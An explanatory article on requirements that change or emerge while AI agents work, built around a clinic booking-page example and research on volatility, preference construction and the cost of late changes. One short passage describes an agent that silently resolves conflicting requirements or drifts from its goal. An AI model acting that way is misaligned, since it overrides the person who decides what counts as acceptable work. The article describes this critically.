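# Requirements that change or emerge while an agent is working

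## What it means for a requirement to change during a task

A requirement is a condition that finished work must meet for the person who asked for it to accept it. Requirements often change while the work is under way. *Why do requirements change?* (Kelly, 2004) already described this as an accepted fact of life for software developers. Requirements also change when people give tasks to AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to reach a goal. People often find out what they want only when they see part of the result, and by then the agent may have spent hours on the earlier request.

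Suppose the manager of a small clinic asks an agent to build an online booking page where patients can choose a doctor, pick a free half-hour slot and receive a confirmation by e-mail. The agent works for an afternoon, then shows her a first version with a list of doctors, a weekly calendar for each and a form for the patient's details. She tries it as a patient would and makes five remarks.

| Her remark | Kind | Effect on the requirements | Effect on the specification |
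|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic closes on Wednesday afternoons. | Disclosure | None; she knew this all along | Gains a line |
| Slots should last twenty minutes, not thirty. | Revision | One requirement replaces another | One line replaces another |
| Patients who don't mind which doctor they see should be able to take the first free slot with anyone. | Emergent requirement | Gains one that she did not have before she saw the page | Gains a line |
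| Leave the page for now and write a letter telling patients about it. | Switch | Those for the page stay as they are; the letter has its own | A second specification begins |
| I made a test booking and no e-mail came. | Correction | None | None; the agent repairs the page |

### Four kinds of change, and a correction

The last two columns differ because a specification is only the written statement of the requirements, the text the agent works from. Here it consists of her short request and whatever she has added since. The remark about Wednesdays changes the specification but not the requirements, because a page offering Wednesday afternoon appointments would have been wrong from the start. The agent could not have learned that from the request.

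*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) makes the same distinction in its formal model of intent, using the example of a user who wants a restaurant in New York. When the user adds that she is vegan, the agent learns more about her intent, but the intent stays the same. When she moves the search to Brooklyn, her intent changes. If she then asks the agent to book a table, she has switched tasks, and the new task inherits details from the old one. The clinic's letter to patients also inherits details, since it has to give the opening hours that the manager has just disclosed.

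An emergent requirement also adds a line to the specification, but the customer did not have it in mind before the work began. The manager only wanted a slot "with anyone" once she saw several calendars side by side and thought of the patient who has to search through all of them. Sommerville (2008), in *Enduring and volatile requirements*, describes emergent requirements as those that appear as the customer's understanding of the system grows during development. Kansas State University's *Discovering Requirements* separates conscious requirements, which customers know and share, from unconscious ones, which are so familiar from daily work that customers don't think to mention them. For example, a nurse who thinks of volume in cubic centimetres will not explain that to a programmer. There are also "undreamed" requirements, which customers have not yet imagined, often because they don't know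 what software could do for them. The Wednesday closing is plausibly an unconscious requirement, and the slot with any doctor is an undreamed one.

The difference affects what an agent can learn by asking. If the agent had asked about opening hours, it would have learned about the Wednesday closing before it built anything. Asking "What else do you need?" would probably not have produced the request for a slot with any doctor, though an agent that had thought of the feature itself could have proposed it. Yet once the manager has spoken, the two remarks look alike, because each adds something. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses "addition" both for details that a user left out and for requirements that she supplies later.

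A revision replaces or removes something the user has already said, whatever the reason. The manager may have typed "half-hour" by mistake, or she may have wanted half an hour until she saw from the calendar how few patients would fit into a morning. In the second case, her remark is both a revision and an emergent requirement, because seeing the work led her to change her request. The two kinds can overlap because "revision" describes how a remark relates to what the user said before, while "emergent" describes when the requirement arose. Zou and colleagues use "revision" only for correcting a mistaken request and call the removal of a detail a retraction.

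In the table, a correction is a user's report that the work fails a requirement she has already stated. For example, the manager asked for a confirmation by e-mail and none came, so the error is in the page, not the specification. This sense is stricter than the everyday one, which also covers a user fixing her own request.

An agent that confuses a bug report with a changed requirement can do damage either way. If it takes the missing e-mail for a change of mind and replaces the confirmation with a message on the screen, it deletes a requirement that the manager still holds. If it takes the twenty-minute slots for a bug report, it will look for a fault in code that did what she asked, and it may leave the old figure in the specification, from where it can get back into later work.

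Human organisations do not always separate the two in their paperwork either. The software company described in *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle* (Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell, 2004) used one change request form for both bug reports and changes to requirements. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections and failure reports, according to how the user pushes back against the agent's output. The manager's complaint about the e-mail would probably count as a failure report under this scheme, and a message labelled a correction may contain information the user had never given. The paper also distinguishes users who keep correcting the output while their goal stays the same from "mind changers", who redirect the goal mid-session. That distinction is closer to the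 one in the table.

Some cases are arguable. The manager asked for "free" slots, but suppose the page offers one on a public holiday. She will say her objection is a correction, because a holiday is obviously not free. But the agent built what she literally asked for, which would make her objection a disclosure. Which it is depends on how much a requirement implies beyond its wording, and reasonable people can disagree about that. Between two companies, the answer can determine who pays for the repair.

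Other remarks mention a change without making one. The manager may ask whether the slot length applies to every doctor, or wonder aloud whether the form should ask for a date of birth and then decide against it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the requirements that remain in effect the user's active intent. In its example, a user who is buying four bags proposes buying two instead. The bill stays at $300 if she then rejects the idea and falls to $150 if she accepts it. The proposal remains in the conversation either way, so an agent also has to track whether the user accepted it.

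One message can do several of these things at once, as Tack and colleagues' scheme allows. "No e-mail came, but make it a text message, most of our patients never read their e-mail" contains a correction, a revision and a disclosure. The revision means the e-mail function no longer needs fixing, but an agent that handled the clauses in order would fix it first.

Engineers measure these changes as requirements volatility, which Nurmuliani and colleagues compute as the number of requirements added, deleted or modified in a given period, divided by the total number of requirements. The manager's request had four requirements: a choice of doctor, free slots, a slot length of half an hour and an e-mail confirmation. She then added two and modified one. Three changes divided by the original four requirements give a volatility of 75 percent for the afternoon. The missing e-mail isn't counted, nor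 is the letter, which belongs to another task. The Wednesday closing counts as much as the slot with any doctor. A high volatility can therefore mean that a user kept changing her mind, or only that nobody asked her enough at the beginning.

### Delegation, agents and harnesses

With a conversational model, the user receives information or advice and does the work herself. When she delegates to an agent, she gives it the authority to carry out the task. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that the agent also gets considerable discretion, because people delegate in short, high-level instructions that do not define how it should proceed. The manager did not say what should happen when two patients pick the same slot at the same moment, so the agent decided. Her request was underspecified, meaning that it left out information that the correct result depends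 on.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives a more demanding definition of good delegation, which includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability, clear specifications of roles and boundaries, clarity of intent, and some mechanism for trust between the parties. Clarity of intent is the hard one to achieve when requirements can emerge during the task. When the manager wrote her request, she could be clear that patients should book online, but not about a feature she hadn't thought of yet.

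*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) describes an agent as a language model embedded in a harness, the software between the model's output and any action in the world. For the booking page, the harness lets the model edit files and open the page in a browser, keeps a record of what the model did earlier, and may require permission before a message goes out to real patients. It also holds the rules for when to stop. Liu distinguishes the harness from the environment, which is the files, browsers and databases that the agent works on.

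The design of the harness affects when and whether an agent responds to a changed requirement. If the harness passes messages to the model only at the end of a run, a remark the manager makes at two o'clock may have no effect until five. If it condenses the record of a long session, the summary has to preserve her latest decision about slot length rather than the previous one.

An acceptance test checks whether finished work meets its specification. For the booking page, one test could be to reserve a slot as a patient and see whether a confirmation reaches the inbox. If the manager then asks for twenty-minute slots, a test written for half-hour slots will reject the correct page, so the agent has to revise the test along with the page. A page can also pass every test and still disappoint the manager, because the tests cover what she wrote down and she may have needed something else.

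### Why a late change costs more in a long run

When a user changes their mind in a chat, the assistant usually just has to write another answer, and little outside the conversation has to be undone. Agents can now work for much longer before the user checks their work. Anthropic has described a project to get its model Claude to build complete applications "without human intervention", and in a run like that the user may see nothing until the application is finished.

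By that time, later decisions depend on earlier ones. The slot length may be built into the database, the calendar display, the reminder messages and the tests. To change it, the agent has to find all of those places, alter them consistently and check that everything else still works. The amount of work depends on how much the agent has built on the requirement. Changing the slot length gets harder with every part that relies on it, while the colour of a button is as easy to change in the fifth hour as in the first.

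Actions also affect things outside the conversation. Zou and colleagues stress this for agents that operate websites, where clicks and typed entries have lasting effects on the site's state. Suppose the booking page has gone live and a patient has reserved 9:30 to 10:00. On a twenty-minute grid that starts at 9:00, her appointment takes up half of the 9:20 slot and all of the 9:40 slot. New code alone cannot resolve this conflict, so someone has to move her appointment or the clinic has to accept an irregular schedule that morning.

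### Changes that do not start with the user

So far every change has come from the manager, but changes can also come from the world. Sommerville contrasts enduring requirements, which come from an organisation's core activity (a hospital will always deal with patients, doctors and treatments), with volatile ones. His volatile requirements include mutable requirements, which change with the organisation's surroundings. For example, when the funding of patient care changes, a hospital may have to collect different information about treatments. Compatibility requirements depend on particular other systems or business processes and may have to change when those do. Consequential requirements arise because the new system changes how people work. For instance, once patients book online, the clinic's receptionist may want a screen of the day's arrivals instead of the paper diary.

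A new privacy law might require the clinic to ask for consent before the booking page stores a patient's reason for visiting, or the company that sends the clinic's text messages might withdraw the service. *Impact of requirements volatility on software architecture* (2019) groups such external dependencies with personnel changes as factors that a software team cannot control. A new clinic manager with different ideas would be a personnel change.

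A requirement can also change because someone discovers that it conflicts with another. Suppose the manager wants patients to be able to book until the last minute, and also wants every doctor to have a final list of the day's patients at seven in the morning. Both requirements are reasonable and neither has changed, but the list can't be final at seven if a patient can book at ten for an eleven o'clock appointment. The conflict may go unnoticed until the agent starts to build the list. The two requirements may also come from different people, in which case the conflict is also a disagreement between them.

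In all these cases the agent may be the first to notice. For example, it may read about the supplier's withdrawal before anyone at the clinic does. The manager still makes the decision, because a requirement is by definition a condition for her to accept the work. The privacy law binds the clinic whether or not she has heard of it, but someone has to tell her about it, and she has to choose among the lawful ways of meeting it. An agent that picks one of two conflicting requirements without telling her has changed the goal on its own authority. An agent that starts pursuing something else when her request hasn't changed shows goal drift.

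This raises two practical questions. The first is how an agent should handle a goal that changes while it works, from the questions it asks at the start to the care it takes with parts that already work. The second is whether delegated work goes better when the user writes a full specification beforehand or releases the work in stages and reviews each result. The booking page gives some support to both approaches. A fuller request would have caught the Wednesday closing and perhaps the slot length, but it would have taken the manager another hour of thought. It would probably have missed the slot with any doctor, which she thought of only when she had a page to look at. Working in stages could have shown her a rough page by mid-afternoon, but she would have had to stop what she was doing to look at it.

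## Why people learn what they want from seeing results

The clinic manager thought of a slot with any doctor only when she had several calendars in front of her. Software engineers meet users like her so often that they have an abbreviation, IKIWISI, for what these users say: "I'll know it when I see it". Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, used it in the title of a 2000 magazine column, *Requirements that Handle IKIWISI, COTS, and Rapid Change*. The phrase echoes US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote in 1964 that he could not define hard-core pornography but knew it when he saw it.

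Boehm's phrase describes the behaviour but doesn't explain why the manager would learn something about her own clinic by looking at a booking page. Writers on software, design and psychology have given different explanations, some of which imply that even careful questions wouldn't have helped. Another possible explanation is that somebody should have asked her better questions.

### Building exposes choices that the request left open

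Brooks (1986) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that a client, even with an engineer's help, cannot specify a modern software product completely and correctly "before having built and tried some versions". He counted the difficulty of drawing software among the reasons it is hard to build. An architect's client can spot a missing door on a floor plan, but no single picture shows a whole program, since one diagram can show the order of operations and another the movement of data. Programs also move and react, which people find hard to imagine from a description. If Brooks was right, it was a mistake to buy software the usual way, with the customer specifying a system, collecting bids and then waiting for delivery. He argued from long experience and offered no measurements, so his essay makes a better case that complete specification is very hard than that it is impossible.

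William Swartout and Robert Balzer had reached a similar position in 1982, in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*. A programmer's choices can change the specification by imposing limits or adding possibilities. For example, if a programmer uses an array to store a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first to come off), the array may put a fixed limit on the stack's depth, and the specification then has to include that limit. A programmer who reuses an existing pattern-matching routine for an editor's search command may find that it also handles wild cards, symbols that stand for any text, and the specification may then grow to include them.

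On the booking page, a limit would feel different to the manager from a new possibility. If the text-message service cuts messages off at 160 characters, she learns what she will have to settle for. If the calendar component the agent picked can also repeat an appointment every week, she may realise that her physiotherapy patients need that. She learns something about what she wants only in the second case. But a programmer who knew both components well could have told her about the limit and the repeat feature before writing any code.

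### Attempting a solution in order to understand the problem

Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, an urban planner, wrote about social problems such as urban poverty, which they called "wicked", in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They argued that the information a planner needs to understand such a problem depends on the planner's idea for solving it.

Suppose the clinic's patients can't get through by phone. If the manager considers hiring a second receptionist, she needs to know when the calls come in. If she considers online booking, she needs to know which patients can judge what kind of appointment they need. She has no reason to collect either fact until she thinks of the solution that depends on it.

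Rittel and Webber did not recommend trial and error, though, because they thought every attempt at a wicked problem has lasting consequences. For example, a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then undo it. A draft of a booking page is much easier to throw away, at least until patients start using it.

Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) describes this process in a session where an architecture teacher helps a student fit a school onto a sloping site. The teacher draws, looks at how the drawing has changed the rest of the plan, including in ways he did not intend, and revises his idea of the problem before he draws again. He was an expert, so inexperience does not explain why he needed the sketch.

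### Preferences that form during a choice

This assumes the manager wants something definite, and that seeing the page helps her work out what would deliver it. Psychologists have questioned that assumption. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people compared a bet with a high chance of a small win to a bet with a low chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been reporting a preference they already held, their choices and prices should have ranked the bets in the same order.

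Slovic drew the general conclusion in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference when someone asks for it, and that the way of asking affects the result. In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson described how this happens. With few options, people tend to weigh each one's advantages against its drawbacks. With many options or little time, they switch to shortcuts, such as dropping every option that fails on one attribute, which can lead to a different choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this research to AI systems and adds that tools make some actions easy and others hard, which affects what their users want. If an agent first shows the manager a weekly calendar, she may therefore want a different page than if it had first shown her a plain list of free times.

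Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, looked for such gaps in what people can say about their own preferences. They borrowed three categories from economics. Buyers can state a preference about a search feature without help, have to see some options to form one about an experience feature, and need technical knowledge to form one about a credence feature. The researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could answer a question directly, ask for examples or ask for an explanation.

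Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People went on to state a preference in 85 percent of cases after asking for examples and in 75 percent after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone.

The study is small, and any written answer counted as a preference, even a hesitant one. It also can't show whether the examples created a preference or only gave people the words for one they already had. Saracay and colleagues assume something closer to the second in their formal model, where the user has a target item from the start and only becomes aware of more of its features. They also tested simulated shoppers based on this model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the shopper to the right item in 57.0 percent of cases when questions alone could bring out every preference, but in only 27.7 percent when some preferences required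 examples or explanations.

### Tools that change the work they serve

Other requirements appear only after people have used the finished tool for a while. John Carroll, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and his colleagues called this the task-artifact cycle. People's tasks set the requirements for a tool, and using the tool changes the tasks, which then set new requirements. Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs grow, argued in 1980 that a program that automates a human activity becomes part of that activity and then has to keep changing or become less useful. Brooks linked such changes to a program's success, because people who like a program try it on cases at the edge of its original purpose and invent new uses for it.

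An agent is unlikely to bring out requirements of this kind in an afternoon, no matter how many drafts it shows. The receptionist will probably not ask for her screen of the day's arrivals until patients have stopped phoning.

### Criteria drift

People who judge the output of language models can change their requirements within minutes. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this "criteria drift". The researchers had built EvalGen to help developers write automatic checks for a model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

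Nine practitioners tried it for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The researchers supplied a prompt that told GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, to describe each in a sentence and not to extract hashtags. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another noticed that some answers repeated a hashtag such as #Nike while others just named the company, and became unsure what the rule about hashtags should cover. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Two participants chose to grade outputs before selecting any criteria, and one of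 them found rules this way that weren't in the prompt.

Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but get some of those criteria from grading outputs. They conclude that nobody can set the criteria completely beforehand. They also doubt that more time would have let participants finalize their criteria, because participants were adapting them to what this particular model produced, and another model would make different mistakes.

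Nine participants are too few to support a claim of impossibility. Most of them also worked on a task the researchers supplied, so they had little reason to have thought about proper nouns before. A participant who moved from "all" to "most" may have come to understand the task better, or may have given up a standard the model could not meet. One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

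*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) takes criteria drift as its premise. It criticises evaluation tools that require criteria up front and presents Attune, a tool that works out scoring criteria from the outputs themselves. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested how steady people's judgments are by having 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart and mixed in with other ideas. The average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual scores were so unsteady that, by the paper's estimate, one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that their view had changed. The weight participants gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed stable.

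Some apparent changes in criteria may therefore be ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistency would explain why a participant goes back and changes a mark, but it hardly explains why a participant states a new rule and gives a reason for it.

Over months, people seem to become harder to satisfy. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, visitors can vote that both answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent, and it rose in every pair. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

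In the paper's model, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below a threshold. Over time, voters either raised this threshold or noticed more flaws, while their ranking of the models stayed stable. Individual voters became harsher, although the study identified them by network address, which several people can share. People whose first recorded vote was in 2024 were also harsher from the start than people who began voting in 2023. Likewise, after a year of working with agents, a user may stop accepting a booking page that once satisfied her, even if she would still prefer it to the same alternatives.

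### Discovery or poor elicitation

In many of these cases, users may only seem to discover requirements, because the person who interviewed them knew too little or stopped too early. An analyst who had built booking pages for ten other clinics would probably have asked what should happen when a patient doesn't mind which doctor she sees. The manager could have answered at once, and nobody would have called the requirement emergent.

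People who know a field can state a good deal of what they want in advance. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared the criteria that people wrote before and after they saw a model's output. Domain experts drew on professional standards, especially before they saw any output. For a system that gives hints on math problems, they required specific strategies, such as applying the order of operations.

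Users may also have a preference they can't put into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared how well written prompts and records of people's choices convey their preferences to an AI agent. As few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as a prompt did, and the researchers attributed the gap between the two methods largely to the fact that people struggle to translate their preferences into prompts. If they are right, a draft helps because users can point to what they want more easily than they can describe it, which is also a reason to show them several drafts.

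The wording of the question matters too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and had then rated 29,347 responses. Their relative priorities did not predict how much weight their ratings gave to length. Similarly, a manager who says that simplicity is important to her has told the agent little about how many fields the form should have. But people who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback did give length less weight. They may have asked because they had just read long answers, so this result does not rule out that they learned this preference from seeing results.

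A better interview also depends on the user answering correctly. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's stated preferences with those their choices revealed. The two were barely correlated (0.113) among people who were comfortable with AI and negatively correlated (−0.550) among those who were not. An interviewer who relied on the stated preferences would have recorded the wrong requirements.

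*Specifying and Prototyping* (Berry and Wing, 1984) suggests that drafts may succeed because the team works through the problem twice, rather than because users see the results. Some of the successful software projects it discusses began with a prototype, and others with a formal specification, written in a language exact enough for a computer to check. In both cases the delivered software was the team's second careful pass, and Berry and Wing wondered whether that mattered more than the choice of method. They looked only at successes and called their conclusions conjectures, though Boehm and two colleagues published an experiment on the same choice that year. The two groups of projects also differ in kind. The formally specified projects include a "Secure Release Terminal", and people can state many security requirements in advance. The prototyped ones include the operating system Unix,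 whose developers were also its users.

The elicitation account works best for familiar products, because somebody has already watched, for example, other clinics go online and knows what receptionists ask for six months later. With a new kind of product, nobody has the experience to know what to ask.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could show some users a draft, give others a long interview with an expert in the field, and have the rest spend the same amount of time revising their written request. If the interview brought out the same requirements as the draft, good questions would work as well as seeing a result. If the users who only revised their request did equally well, revision alone would be enough.

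Such a result would not show whether users had their preferences before they saw the draft. To find out, researchers could assign different first drafts at random, let everyone see all the drafts by the end and compare the final requirements. If users already had their preferences, they should want much the same page whichever draft they saw first. If the first draft shaped those preferences, people who began with a calendar would be more likely to keep asking for one. Some users would also have to judge the same draft twice, as participants did in the study by Zhang and colleagues, to show how much their answers vary when the draft doesn't change. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments come closest to this design, but their participants priced bets, which is a very different task from deciding how a clinic should take bookings.

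## How often software requirements change, and what it costs

A software team can count the changes to its requirements without knowing whether users discovered them while looking at a draft or could have stated them at the start. The usual measure is volatility, the number of requirements added, deleted or modified divided by the total number. The clinic's booking page had a volatility of 75 percent.

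The result depends on the period it covers. Nurmuliani and colleagues applied this measure to one release of a large commercial product with about 120 developers. They reported an overall volatility of 6 percent, which they called tolerable. Their monthly figures range from 16.85 percent in May 2002 to zero in November, and the eight months from April to November add up to about 41 percent. So the 6 percent seems to be a monthly average, and a much larger share of the requirements may have changed over the eight months.

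The result also depends on how finely the team divides its requirements. If the clinic manager had written "send a confirmation by e-mail" and "include the time of the appointment" on separate lines, her list would have had five requirements instead of four, and the result for the same afternoon would have been 60 percent.

A plain count also gives a reworded sentence the same weight as a new module. In the release that Nurmuliani and colleagues studied, most modifications reworded a requirement to make it clearer, without necessarily changing what it meant. One remedy is to weight changes by effort, dividing the effort spent changing a requirement by the original estimate for it. If a team expected a feature to take ten days and then spent fifteen days changing it, its volatility is 150 percent.

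All of these measures need a starting list of requirements. Ovaska (2004), in *Measuring Requirement Evolution*, objected that they assume people can see every requirement during the early analysis, and so don't account for requirements that emerge later. For projects that never settle on a list, slides from the University of Southern California suggest counting changes to an "operational capability", meaning something the system enables people to do. That may suit agents better, since their users often begin with a few sentences.

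### What a monthly rate does over two years

Other writers measure growth in requirements. *COSYSMO Requirements Volatility Workshop* (Valerdi and Peña, 2010) distinguishes creep, in which requirements increase in number or scope, from churn, in which people keep reworking them without necessarily adding any. A project with a lot of churn can have high volatility even if its requirements don't grow.

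The best-known growth rates come from Capers Jones, an American specialist in software measurement. He measured a program's size in function points, a score calculated from its inputs, outputs, inquiries, files and interfaces. *Estimating Software Requirements* (Xia, 2003) summarises his figures, which show requirements changing by 1 to more than 3 percent a month after they are first defined, while the team analyses, designs and codes. Jones's default for estimates is 2 percent a month.

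If a project grows each month by 2 percent of its original size, it will be 24 × 2 = 48 percent larger after two years. If it grows each month by 2 percent of the previous month's size, the growth compounds to 61 percent (1.02²⁴ = 1.61). A program planned at 1,500 function points would end up at 2,220 in the first case and about 2,410 in the second.

| Growth per month | After 24 months, simple | After 24 months, compound |
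|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 13% |
| 1% | 24% | 27% |
| 2% | 48% | 61% |
| 3% | 72% | 103% |

According to Xia, joint design sessions with users, combined with prototypes, can bring the rate down from 2 to perhaps 0.5 percent. Many changes begin only when users see the screens, so an early prototype brings those changes forward. Part of the improvement may come from when counting starts, because changes that users request during prototyping no longer count as growth during coding.

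It is less clear how much change is too much. *Requirements Change* (Davis, Nurmuliani and colleagues, 2008) cites estimates that between 20 and 53 percent of the original requirements change before a project ends. It also cites two writers who reported that projects ran late or over budget whenever changes exceeded half a percent to one percent a month. By that standard, Jones's average project would run late or over budget. NASA's *Software Requirements Volatility* sets more generous limits, which fall from 40 percent at the critical design review to 20 percent at the system integration review and 10 percent at the test readiness review.

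The effect of requirement changes can also depend on when they arrive. *Impact of Software Requirement Volatility Pattern on Project Dynamics* (2011) describes earlier simulations in which the same amount of change had different effects on effort, schedule and errors depending on whether change requests rose, tapered off or peaked in the middle.

### What managers remembered and what projects recorded

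In *A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance*, Zowghi and Nurmuliani (2002) examined whether projects with changing requirements tend to be late and expensive. They sent a questionnaire to 430 Australian software companies and received 92 replies, 52 of them completed questionnaires from companies that developed software. Each respondent described one project from the previous two years.

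The respondents rated statements such as "Requirements fluctuated in the later stages" on a five-point scale, rather than counting changes. The final score used two statements about instability and three about disagreement between stakeholders, the people with an interest in the project. A project whose stakeholders disagreed could therefore score high even if few of its requirements changed.

Projects with more volatile requirements were less likely to finish on time (correlation −0.41) or stay within budget (−0.31), both moderate associations. In a statistical model, each additional point on the volatility score multiplied the odds of finishing on time by 0.37, which would reduce a 50 percent chance to about 27 percent. Adding project or company size to the model did not improve the prediction.

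Zowghi and Nurmuliani call this an impact, but a single survey can't establish causation. The respondents answered from memory, and a manager whose project ran late may remember more fluctuation than there was. Delay can also cause requirements to change, because a longer project gives the market more time to change. Poor management may also cause both unstable requirements and missed deadlines.

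Project records don't rely on people's memory. Nurmuliani and colleagues read 16 months of change request forms for their release. There were 78, of which 42 concerned requirements. They traced the changes mainly to shifts in market demand, the developers' growing understanding of the product, and decisions by the organisation, such as reducing the scope. Of the 37 requests that made only one kind of change, 21 added a requirement, most often to improve the design. So developers discovered missing requirements as they worked, even without a user watching. Nurmuliani (2007), in *Investigating Requirements Volatility during Software Development Projects*, followed a second release at the same company.

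The forms from the first release included estimates of effort, but these were hard to make because the company did no formal analysis of how a change would affect other parts of the product. A government software project that ran from April 2009 to August 2010 had firmer figures, because its customer and supplier had to agree on the effort for each change before the supplier could invoice for it. The team of about 15 developers and analysts tried to define all the requirements first, then did design, coding and testing in order. It recorded 282 changes, and only 40 of the 240 requirements stayed as they were. The changes took 2,405.5 of the project's 4,222 working days, or 57 percent.

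Less than half of that money went on mistakes. Changes that both sides regarded as opportunities to improve the system took 1,677 days, against 559 days for defects in the specification. 31 percent of the requirements accounted for 80 percent of the cost. Requirements with more dependencies on others tended to change more (rank correlation 0.59). Business complexity made no difference, and technically complex requirements changed slightly less than simple ones. The project's managers had expected complexity to lead to change.

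The records also suggest that requirements changed partly because users discovered new ones and partly because analysts had failed to ask about them. Half of the changes to the project's overall vision came up in demonstrations or reviews of the system. The project manager thought that many of the changes caused by an unclear specification could have been caught earlier with better analysis, but fewer of those that came from the customer's own organisation. This was one manager's judgment about one project.

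### Where the steep cost curve comes from

Boehm's textbook *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) contains a chart that many later writers have redrawn. In the chart, fixing a requirements error costs about 40 times as much during acceptance testing, when users try the system, as it does while the team is still writing the requirements. Another of Boehm's curves, for large projects, shows the cost rising about a hundredfold before delivery. The software development writer Steve McConnell gave the usual explanation, that changing one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user documentation.

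Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for evidence that issues become harder to resolve the longer they are left, and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. The book drew on large systems of the 1970s at IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and the defence company TRW. The original studies did not publish their data points, and for two of them it is unclear whether "cost" meant effort or money. A 2004 NASA report listed nine sources for the effect, but according to Menzies and colleagues, only Boehm's book used real project data and four of the others were invented examples.

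Other evidence is mixed. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that fixing a defect on large projects cost far more after delivery than early on, 137 times as much at Toshiba and 117 times at IBM, though they did not provide the raw data. Boehm himself had found that the cost rose much less steeply on small projects. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, some non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

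Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their working time by the minute. For each defect, they compared the phase in which it arose with the phase in which the team removed it. A requirements defect took a median of 13 minutes to resolve when the team caught it in a requirements review, 10 minutes in unit testing, 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. The times varied so widely that these differences could have been due to chance. Only one comparison in the study showed a reliable increase, by a factor of three.

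The result is good evidence against a hundredfold increase as a general law, at least before delivery, but weaker evidence that delay adds no work. The teams all used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews, and a typical project had six people and lasted about two months. The data stop at delivery, so they can't be used to test the ratios from Toshiba and IBM. Menzies and colleagues also divided the time spent in each phase by the number of defects removed, which can hide a few defects that took very long to fix. The middle half of the times for requirements defects spanned 20 minutes in the first review and 108 minutes in system testing, so some late repairs may have taken much longer than most.

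This study also differs from the clinic case because its defects had to be fixed to make the product correct, whereas the manager's twenty-minute slots replaced a requirement that the agent had met. *Characterizing the impact of requirements volatility on systems engineering effort* (2015), which deals with changed requirements directly, combines earlier research with the judgment of experts in five workshops and concludes that a change adds more effort the later it comes. The experts named poor initial understanding of the system and the customer's needs as the leading cause of volatility.

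Valerdi and Peña had explained the added effort by the need to redo designs, tests and deployment plans, and had proposed a formula for including it in cost estimates:

effective requirements = original requirements × (1 + w × percentage changed ÷ 100)

A team with 200 requirements, 20 percent of which change, should plan for 240 if the weight w is 1, or 260 if late rework raises w to 1.5. The formula makes the assumption explicit, but somebody still has to choose the weight, and Valerdi and Peña acknowledged a lack of data for measuring the effect.

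In the government project, the median cost of a change tended to fall after the requirements phase, but it rose sharply in acceptance testing for changes to the vision and the specification. Acceptance testing, the last phase, accounted for 38 percent of all spending on changes. The records can't show whether late changes cost more because the team had to undo finished work or because users asked for bigger things once they had the system in front of them. This evidence from a single project makes it plausible that lateness itself raises the cost of a change, but nobody has established by how much for projects in general.

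### The cost of refusing a change

Davis and colleagues think most research on volatility can lead teams to make the mistake of rejecting changes to keep costs down, because it compares projects by cost, delay and defects but not by whether customers got what they needed. They call what the document contains a "requirement" and what people want a "need". For the clinic, their "requirement" corresponds to the specification, and their "need" corresponds to the requirements.

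They argue that the cost that matters is the cost of satisfying the customer. This includes the cost of development, which depends on the original specification and the changes to it, but which could also be reduced by leaving out features without improving the software. It also includes the mismatch between the original specification and the original needs, and the mismatch between changes to the specification and changes in the needs. If needs change and the specification doesn't, the second mismatch grows, even if the project finishes on time and within budget.

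Suppose the clinic manager had accepted the half-hour slots to avoid a delay. A doctor could then see eight patients in a four-hour morning instead of twelve. None of the measures in the Australian survey would have captured this loss.

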